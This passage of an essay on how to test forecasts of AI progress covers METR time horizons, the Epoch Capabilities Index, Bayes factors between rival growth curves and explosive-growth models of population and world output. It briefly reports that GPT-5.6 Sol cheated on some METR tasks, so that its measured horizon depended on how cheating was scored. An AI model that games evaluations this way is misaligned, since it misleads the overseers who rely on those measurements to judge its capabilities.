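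The suite was also running out of hard tasks. None takes longer than 30 hours, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". In May 2026, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Cotra's January forecast put nearly 80% of its probability above that level, so METR had to change its tasks before anyone could properly check the forecast.

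METR doesn't measure every model. By August it still had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The longest measured horizon can therefore be shorter than the longest actual one, which makes forecasts of fast progress look less accurate than they are.

### A bug and a new task suite

According to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*, METR published an estimate of about 14.5 hours for the model's time horizon on 20 February 2026, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, and corrected it to about 12 hours on 3 March. A forecast of 9 hours would have been too low by a factor of 1.6 compared with the first estimate and 1.3 compared with the corrected one.

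The cause was a penalty on steep slopes in METR's code, a common way to stop a curve from following noise too closely. It made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong AI succeeds at most tasks, so the data determine the high part of its curve, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at too long a task length. For a weak AI, which fails at most tasks, the data determine the low part, and the shallower curve crosses 50% at too short a length. The bug therefore raised the horizons of strong models by up to a fifth and tended to lower those of weak ones, which made progress look slightly faster than it was.

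Replacing the tasks can change the measured pace by more. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its suite, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

Costa found that horizons on version 1.1 of the suite scale as horizons on version 1.0 raised to the power b = 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. If b were 1, version 1.1 would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. At 1.206, a doubling on version 1.0 corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on version 1.1, so a 207-day doubling time becomes 172 days. Someone who correctly forecast progress on version 1.0 would appear to have underestimated it when scored on version 1.1.

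The size of this effect is uncertain because the comparison includes only seven models. The 207 days become 203 at one end of the interval and 149 at the other. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, although they have errors too. Costa calculated that a comparison this small can reliably detect a departure from b = 1 only if it is about 25% or larger.

The relationship between two tests' scores can also depend on the units. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in percentages but 0.98 after a transformation that stretches scores near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who extends an old MMLU trend with MMLU-Pro scores must choose between these two relationships, and six models don't provide enough data to determine which is right.

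### Inferring algorithmic progress

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing models of similar performance from different dates and attributing the fall in training compute to better algorithms. These estimates can be biased because developers don't choose the size of their training runs at random, and those with the best algorithms often also have the most compute.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the following are true:

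- Each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by 1 point.
- Better algorithms add 0.5 points a year, as much as 3.2 times more compute would.
- The average developer's compute grows 5-fold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.
- A developer with ten times the average compute also has better algorithms, worth an extra 0.3 points.

The capability of a model trained with compute C in year t is then

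capability = log₁₀C + 0.5t + 0.3(log₁₀C − 0.7t) = 1.3 log₁₀C + 0.29t

A researcher who sees only compute, date and capability will recover the second form of the equation, which attributes to compute some of the progress that came from algorithms. To keep capability constant, log₁₀C must fall by 0.29/1.3 = 0.22 a year, so the researcher reports that algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. The smaller model that matches last year's larger one comes from a developer with below-average algorithms for its date, so the saving in compute understates what the average developer achieved.

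A backtest wouldn't reveal this mistake as long as compute kept growing at the same rate, because the true equation and the researcher's version both predict that the average developer gains 1.2 points a year. If compute growth halved to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, the true gain would be 0.85 points and the researcher would predict about 0.75. A timeline model that used the 1.7-fold figure would also be wrong. If compute grows 5-fold a year, effective compute takes 5 years to grow by six orders of magnitude at the true rate and 6.5 years at the reported one.

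Missing data can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Some researchers track how fast the least compute used to reach a given capability level falls. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first recorded model at the level of xAI's Grok 3, and it plausibly used less compute, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much. Leaving out such a model overstates the compute first needed to reach that level. If the first recorded model used 10²⁶ FLOP and a model a year later needed 10²⁵, algorithms seem to have improved tenfold. If an unrecorded model had already reached that level with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the improvement was only fivefold.

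Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's figure in the Bio Anchors replay was 3-fold a year, while METR's eight-parameter model uses 5-fold for the start of 2026. One estimate of how quickly smaller models catch up with earlier frontier models was 58-fold a year (1.76 orders of magnitude), and dropping two models lowered it to 44-fold. These figures don't all measure the same thing. A small model can catch up partly by learning from a larger model's outputs, and the larger model's compute isn't counted in the small model's total. The catch-up rate may therefore far overstate how much algorithms improve the best models.

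The range is so wide that forecasters can pick whichever figure makes the model look right, so they should choose their estimate before running a hindcast.

### The new Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI revised the ECI on 4 November 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, cites better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change.

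The revised Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) still uses an S-curve to relate a model's benchmark score to the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the new version starts with a wide range of possible capabilities, difficulties and slopes, then finds which combinations make the observed scores likely. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, and the 90% interval leaves out the highest and lowest 5%. Each combination includes every model, so the probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of combinations in which it has the higher capability.

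The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that a score varies around its expected value μ with a standard deviation of

2s × √(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. The noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, but those scores still provide less information about capability because the S-curve is nearly flat there. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model in which the noise stays constant. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives an ECI of 161.6, with an error of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives 176, with an error of 4 points. That is about five times as large. Under Epoch AI's assumption that noise shrinks near the ends, the error would still be about 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%.

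The statistical distribution in the new version can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces a score of 100% with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. They might, because on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 (Epoch AI's figure for the reasoning test ARC-AGI), the S-curve places an expected score of 99.9% at a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for 99%. The model's other scores and the allowance for noise would pull the estimate back, so the real effect should be much smaller than 11 points. The choice matters most for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores and which forecasters most want to measure.

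Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, and places every other model relative to them. If new data showed that the gap between these two was 10% smaller than it had seemed, they would still be 20 points apart, so all other gaps would grow by 11%. A trend of 15 points a year would become 16.7, and a model that would have scored 169 would score 171.

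Smaller revisions happen all the time. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index fits all results jointly, so a new result can shift a model's ECI even if that model's own scores haven't changed. Developers may also report only their best results, which would bias the index upwards for their models.

Before the revision, Epoch AI gave o3 an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. GPT-6 Astra fell short of Cotra's forecast by 3 points, about the width of that interval, so the forecast's error could be mostly measurement error.

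Growth in both the ECI and time horizons sped up in 2024, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared flaw in measurement could explain this, since people choose and design benchmarks partly in response to what AI models can do. This makes the agreement between the two measures weaker evidence of a real acceleration, though the acceleration may still have been real.

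### When a good forecast fails

Suppose the best AI's true time horizon on some date is 10 hours. A good model forecast 11 hours and a bad one forecast 20, and a forecast passes if it comes within a factor of 1.5 of the published figure. The verdict depends on when someone checks:

| Published horizon | Good model (11 hours) | Bad model (20 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate: 18 hours | Fails, off by 1.64 | Passes, off by 1.11 |
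| After a 20% correction: 14.4 hours | Passes, off by 1.31 | Passes, off by 1.39 |
| After a new measurement with longer tasks: 11.5 hours | Passes, off by 1.05 | Fails, off by 1.74 |

Revisions of this size are plausible. If we treat the interval for Opus 4.6 as symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it corresponds to a typical error of about a factor of 1.9. With errors that large, a forecast that matched the true horizon exactly would pass 47% of the time and a forecast of twice the true horizon would pass 28% of the time, so a pass would favour the exact forecast by a Bayes factor of only 1.7. Halving the error on the logarithmic scale would change the pass rates to 79% and 19% and raise the Bayes factor to about 4.

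Requiring several successes doesn't solve the problem. The example validation standard given earlier required eight out of ten forecasts to be within a factor of 1.5. If the measurements had independent errors as large as those for Opus 4.6, a perfect forecaster would meet that standard about 4% of the time. Anyone setting such a standard should first check how likely a perfect forecaster would be to meet it.

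### Better data for future checks

Freezing the data vintage prevents later revisions from changing the result unnoticed. The forecaster names the dataset, its version and the date on which to read the outcome, then keeps a copy. Costa's audit does this for all its sources. But a frozen copy also preserves mistakes, and anyone who froze METR's data at the end of February 2026 still has the old time horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. It is therefore better to score a forecast against both the frozen data, to see how well the forecaster predicted the number METR would publish, and the latest data, which are usually a better guide to what AI could do.

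When a benchmark changes, its developers can run the same AI models on the old and new versions. Costa estimates that METR would have needed about 31 common models, instead of seven, to detect a 10% departure from b = 1 if the additional models covered the same range of capability. About ten would be enough if they covered twice that range on the logarithmic scale, so it helps to include some very weak and very strong models. Costa recommends using a fixed group of open-weight models for repeated tests. Researchers can keep running these models, whereas a developer may withdraw a closed one.

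Forecasters also need to allow for errors on both axes of a graph. Ordinary regression assumes that the horizontal values are exact, and errors in them usually make the fitted line too flat. Suppose the true compute of a group of models varies with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the estimates have independent errors of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. The fitted slope will then be

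1² ÷ (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

times the true slope, so the forecaster will underestimate the effect of compute by a fifth. More data of the same quality won't fix this. Methods that include the errors in both variables can, provided the forecaster has a reasonable idea of their size. The same problem affects fits to economic history, where many of the oldest figures are rough guesses.

Even these methods can't detect a flaw that affects all of METR's measurements in the same way. To detect one, another organization would have to measure many of the same models using its own tasks and human completion times.

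## Why near-term evidence barely separates rival long-term models

Better data would make near-term checks fairer, but might not show which long-term model is right. Models whose dates for full automation differ by decades can predict almost the same results for next year. How strongly evidence can favour one model over another depends on how much their predictions differ relative to the noise. Models A and B, which gave the same arrival date for different reasons, were an extreme case. In less extreme cases, we can calculate how much evidence we would need to tell two models apart.

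### How much one observation is worth

Suppose model A predicts a value μA and model B predicts μB. Under either model, the observation x scatters around the prediction in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The Bayes factor for A over B is the ratio of the two normal densities at x, and its logarithm is

ln(Bayes factor) = [(x − μB)² − (x − μA)²] / (2σ²)

If A is right, then x = μA + e, where e is a random error that averages zero. Writing Δ for the gap between the two predictions (μA − μB), the bracket becomes (Δ + e)² − e², or Δ² + 2Δe. The term with e averages out, which leaves

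expected ln(Bayes factor) = Δ² / (2σ²)

If B is right, B gains the same amount on average. The logarithms add across independent observations, and moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes a total of ln 20, about 3.0.

Two models might forecast time horizons half a doubling apart, such as 10 hours and 14 hours. The typical error in Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon was a factor of 1.9, or 0.93 doublings. With that much error, one measurement adds an average of 0.5²/(2 × 0.93²) = 0.145 to the natural log of the odds favouring the correct model, which moves even odds to 1.16 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes about 21 independent measurements, and the METR data that Fithian reanalysed covered only 26 AIs.

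By chance, a single measurement this noisy points to the wrong model 39% of the time, and 21 measurements combined still do so 11% of the time.

The measurement errors are also highly correlated between models, according to Kwa and colleagues. If the correlation is 0.5 and the gap stays at half a doubling, the expected total can't exceed 0.145/0.5 = 0.29, or odds of 1.3 to 1, however many AIs METR measures. ErnestScribbler estimated that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than the gap in this example.

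Shared errors distort estimates of the growth rate less, because they move all the points up or down together. Time-horizon data are therefore more useful for distinguishing models that predict different growth rates, but only once those rates have had time to produce different horizons.

### How long rival curves stay together

Suppose one model has the time horizon doubling every 4 months forever. In another, the first doubling also takes 4 months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the superexponential case of the *AI 2027* timelines model. With the same noise of 0.93 doublings, they compare as follows:

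| Months from now | Doublings, constant pace | Doublings, accelerating | Gap | Measurements needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 0.04 | About 2,900 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 0.39 | 35 |
| 18 | 4.50 | 5.67 | 1.17 | 4 |
| 24 | 6.00 | 8.70 | 2.70 | 1 |

The two models are practically indistinguishable for the first year, and by the end of the second year a single measurement would usually be enough to tell them apart. But the accelerating curve becomes infinite after 40 months, so a forecaster who waits for clear evidence will have used up about half the warning time.

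Halving the measurement noise would cut the number of measurements needed to a quarter. But the example understates the number needed, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the starting pace exactly and leaves out real fluctuations in AI progress, which also belong in σ.

The choice of scoring rule can also matter more than the difference between rival forecasts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's measured time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Extrapolating from o3 with a 207-day doubling time gave about 8 hours for that date, and a 118-day doubling time gave about 24, so which forecast looked better would have depended on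 the scoring rule.

### Four curves through METR's data

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares rival curves using METR's actual results. Like the ECI, it estimates an ability for each AI and a difficulty for each task. Longer tasks tend to be harder, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

The author tried four curves for how ability grows over time. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of task length, so a straight line means the time horizon grows exponentially. With a quadratic curve, ability accelerates. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve eventually levels off.

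| Ability over time | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | |

The linear and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for reaching the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for reaching the 125-year horizon, a possible requirement for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder.

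All four models fit about equally well. The author compared them by leaving out one result at a time and scoring how well each model, fitted to the rest, predicted it. The scores differed by at most about 6 points. They are estimates summed over all the task results, so a 6-point difference is weaker evidence than it would be for a log Bayes factor, where it would be large. The largest difference also fell to about 3 points when the author included METR's older data. Leaving out one result at a time is also a poor test of extrapolation.

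The data did count against slower-than-exponential growth, which the power-law fit did not support. But in the fit of a curve with a finite-time singularity, the singularity's estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained essentially no information about when, if ever, one would occur.

One of the METR staff who replied in the comments pointed out that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four curves to the full data and still couldn't distinguish them. All four fit poorly around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the trend bends in a way that no single smooth curve captures well.

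The staff also disputed the post's claim that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR ignored differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. They said METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks alike, so the curve already reflects much of this variation. The author conceded that the post had misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who works with METR agreed with the post's definition of an 80% horizon, but got longer horizons than METR's with a similar model. The statistician suspected that the post had treated errors in estimated task times as real differences in difficulty.

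For long-range dates, this dispute matters less than the choice of curve. Adopting the post's stricter definition of the 80% horizon delays the 125-year date by 20 months on the linear curve and 10 on the quadratic one. Switching from the linear curve to the quadratic one brings the date forward by 34 to 44 months.

### A plateau that had already failed

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted an S-curve (sigmoid) to METR's time horizons. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The most recent model in their data was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025.

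An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the horizon in June 2025. The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but we can estimate it from METR's measurements from that summer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve's June value was between these two, its ceiling was between 3.1 and 3.7 hours.

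Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that ceiling with a horizon of about 5 hours. Anthropic released it five days after the last model in the sample, and Cotra was already using METR's measurement in January, before the paper's date. METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and even the bottom of the 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. By November, GPT-6 Astra had a reported horizon of 40 hours, more than ten times the ceiling. METR had changed some of its tasks by then, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

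Yet the S-curve had fitted the original data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. This is probably because Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm. On a linear scale, missing a two-hour horizon by 10% adds far more error than missing GPT-2's two-second horizon completely. The fit therefore depended mostly on the latest few models, whose horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two errors is unfair.

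Its main proposal was a different model that multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI's basic abilities and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026 respectively. It stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. By November, the exponential implied about 13 hours and the two-part model implied less, so a measurement of 40 hours counts against both.

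A plateau is still possible. The paper proves that multiplying several staggered S-curves produces roughly exponential growth at first, then slower growth, and finally a plateau after the last curve flattens. Whether progress levels off therefore depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives in time, and the authors say this can be judged only from knowledge of the field. They said they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

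How high would a plateau have to be to escape detection so far? If the horizon has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, a simple S-curve falls short of the exponential it started out on by

shortfall = −log₂(1 − f) doublings

At 10% of the ceiling, the shortfall is 0.15 doublings, and with the same noise as before, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take over 200 independent measurements. At 50%, the shortfall is one doubling, which takes about five measurements. At 80%, it is 2.3 doublings, and one measurement is enough. A ceiling of 400 hours would therefore be nearly impossible to detect at today's 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues had made the same point without numbers, writing that without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict" when a plateau will come.

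The later measurements rule out a ceiling of a few hours. They count against a ceiling of 20 hours, though a single noisy result can't exclude it, and they provide almost no evidence about a ceiling of several hundred hours. They also can't exclude a plateau on work that METR's tasks don't cover.

### Same benchmarks, different conclusions

Even perfect benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle the argument, because people also disagree about what benchmarks imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who had a median AGI date of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially on how much benchmark progress indicates progress towards AGI. If both expect the same score next year, getting that score won't be evidence for one view over the other.

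In the AI Digest survey of 421 forecasters, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025 than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The mean accuracy score was −0.014 for those with shorter timelines and 0.059 for those with longer timelines, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39). Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2.

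Everyone was forecasting the same few benchmarks in a single year, so this doesn't prove that timelines and forecasting skill are unrelated. If 2025 had brought another surprise as large as o3, the group with shorter timelines might well have forecast more accurately.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered more subjects over a longer period. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions with known outcomes. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

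The AI questions taken alone do show a difference. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

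All four outcomes largely reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Counting them as one observation gives a Bayes factor of perhaps two to four in favour of the experts, whereas multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent would give about 65. The experts' advantage also disappeared in the overall scores, partly because they were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

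It seems reasonable to give forecasters' records on questions about AI more weight when judging their views on AI, but a good record on benchmarks supports only the part of a long-term forecast that depends on benchmarks. A forecaster who correctly predicted scores on the MATH benchmark could still be wrong about whether an AI that excels at it can run a laboratory.

### Indicators that do separate the models

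Forecasters can still test rival models before the final outcome is known, because the models' predictions for some quantities differ sharply well before then. According to the formula, the best quantities to check have a large gap between the predictions, little noise, and a close connection to what the forecasters disagree about.

Near-term evidence can separate models that differ enough on the overall pace of progress. Suppose one model has the ECI rising by 15 points a year and another by 30. Half-yearly changes in the ECI since mid-2023 had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the random variation over a year would be about 6.1 points. The expected log Bayes factor after one year is 15²/(2 × 6.1²) = 3.0, or odds of about 20 to 1. At that level of noise, a doubling of the pace would be clear within a year, but a 20% increase would take decades to confirm.

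The speed of AI research may be the most useful indicator, because takeoff models predict that AI will accelerate it and simple trend models leave this out. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. If that is a 90% interval, one such estimate gives an expected log Bayes factor of about 2.0 between a model that predicts 1.2 and one that predicts 2. It would take 14 of the time-horizon measurements in the first example to provide as much evidence.

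Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability grows through both more compute and better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to more than double for the total to double. If each had contributed half of the growth, software progress would have to triple. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
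2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as researchers. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep going at the same pace. This brings the estimate to about 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold, which fits the estimate. But the estimate is sensitive to the second step. If software progress has to rise 2.5-fold, labour must rise 6.3-fold under equal weights (0.5 for labour), but only 3.7-fold if labour's weight is 0.7.

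METR's estimate is also hard for outsiders to use as a test. The acceleration could partly reflect growth in compute, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace.

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If newer models improved on benchmarks without helping researchers, the speed-up should have been close to 1. But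 this was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal, so it doesn't show that AI also speeds up choosing what to work on.

### What each model rules out

A model is easiest to test when it gives a very low probability to something that could soon happen. ryan_greenblatt recalled an argument for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 that relied on large increases in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers). Even with errors as large as those for Opus 4.6, GPT-5's much shorter horizon favoured METR's long-run trend over that forecast by more than 6 to 1.

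But Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only six months later. The August result was strong evidence against a particular date, but much weaker evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning would speed up progress. Supporters can keep defending a model by moving the date after each miss, so they should state in advance which results they would not expect to see.

*METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent growth of about tenfold a year to the same scale-up of reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months still equals growth of about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown has not yet appeared, with about a year left.

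| Model | What would count strongly against it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve with its inflection in June 2025 | Horizons well above 4 hours | Ruled out |
| Two-part curve for basic abilities and reasoning | Rapid growth after July 2026 | In trouble: about 40 hours, against a forecast below 13 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of several hundred hours | Horizons above that ceiling | Untested |
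| Exponential growth | Doubling times that keep shrinking | Latest doubling time of 3.6 months, just below the fitted range of 3.7 to 5.1 |
| Accelerating growth | A constant doubling time for another two years | Untested |
| Temporary boost from reinforcement learning | Tenfold annual growth continuing into 2028 | Undecided |
| Benchmark gains that barely help research | A large, well-measured research speed-up | Under pressure, mostly from evidence at one company |

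Some tests can also provide much stronger evidence for one side than for the other. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% while domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result favors the experts by a Bayes factor of 9, whereas if he doesn't, it favors the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09.

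## Fitting explosive-growth models to economic history

METR's time-horizon data go back only to 2019, which is one reason why different curves fit them about equally well. Historical records of population and output cover thousands of years, and forecasters have used them to fit models with a finite-time singularity. In 1960, three researchers in an electrical engineering department used such a model to calculate that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

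### Why the solution becomes infinite

Let Y be the size of an economy or a population. In the explosive models, its growth rate rises with Y:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The growth rate is aY^b, so b measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by Y^(1+b) and integrating from a starting date t₀, when Y = Y₀, gives

1/Y^b = 1/Y₀^b − ab(t − t₀)

If b is above zero, the right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

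t = t₀ + 1/(abY₀^b)

At that date 1/Y^b is zero, so Y is infinite. The initial growth rate is g₀ = aY₀^b, so the time remaining is 1/(b·g₀). An economy growing by 4% a year has 50 years left if b = 0.5 and 25 if b = 1. The forecast date depends only on the current growth rate and b. Current growth is easy to measure, but estimating b requires a record long enough for Y to have changed a great deal, which is why these models need ancient data.

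### More people, more ideas

Growth might rise with population size because ideas can be shared. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a million. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this on two assumptions.

The first comes from Malthus. When people have more than a subsistence income, the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Output is A·p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is less than 1 because land is limited. Holding income per person at the subsistence level ȳ gives

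p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

so better technology supports more people. If 1 − α is a third, a 1% improvement in technology raises the population by about 3%.

The second assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Technology then grows at a rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two gives

growth rate of population = g·p/(1 − α)

which is the explosive equation with b = 1. More people produce more ideas, which support more people.

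Using population estimates going back to one million BC, Kremer found that annual population growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points with each additional billion people. This relationship gives a growth rate of 0.47% for the 900 million people alive in 1800, compared with a recorded 0.58%, and 1.6% for the 3 billion alive in 1960, compared with 2.0%. For 1980 it gives 2.3%, but the recorded rate was 1.8%.

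A separate test compares isolated regions, so it doesn't depend on estimates of ancient world population. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500, the regions' technology ranked in order of their size. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang and fire-making. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order if size made no difference. The regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so the test can't isolate the effect of population, but it supports the mechanism with evidence from outside the time series.

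### A doomsday forecast that has come due

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had fitted the same kind of curve three decades before Kremer. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, discarding any that seemed to be copied from one another, and obtained

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical deviation from the data was 7%, and the standard error of the final date was only 5.5 years. They were probably joking about Friday the 13th, but the fit was real.

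| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 56% too high |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 | |

For over thirty years the forecast looked good, if anything too low. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the population was still higher than the formula predicted.

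Someone who compared growth rates could have seen the formula failing in the mid-1980s, about ten years before its population figure became too high. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which was 1.9% in 1975 and 2.4% in 1985. Actual growth was about 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. According to an essay published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula's population figure still looked right in the mid-1980s because the actual population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, and the formula took decades to catch up.

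Even a formal test could miss the change. Using data up to 1990, Kremer ran a standard test for a break in the relationship at 1970. He found little evidence of one when he weighted the observations by the length of time they covered, but he did find one without the weights. He still thought on economic grounds that something had changed, because population growth was below trend in rich and peaceful conditions rather than after a war or plague. Kremer's fuller model accounts for people having fewer children at high incomes, but hardly anyone was rich enough for this to matter during most of the two thousand years behind the doomsday formula.

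The good fit showed that growth rose with population during the period when extra income led to more surviving children, but it gave almost no information about what would happen once extra income stopped having that effect. The standard error of 5.5 years measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation was correct, and didn't account for the possibility that it was wrong.

Von Foerster and colleagues described a kind of backtest. They calculated that, with the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured these errors against their own date of 2026, which was also a forecast, so the shrinking errors don't show that the predictions were approaching the truth. Successive fits of one equation to a growing dataset can converge on a wrong date.

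They had stated clearly, though, that doomsday would come if the population kept growing as it had for two millennia, and they wanted governments to prevent this by reducing family size to just above two children. A defender could therefore say that the condition was not met, so the miss doesn't count against the model. But almost any extrapolation could be defended the same way, and the paper expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

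### Roodman's model of world output

The obvious repair is to replace population with output, since economies can grow without more people. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted an explosive model to gross world product (GWP), the total output of all countries. It also allows for chance:

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

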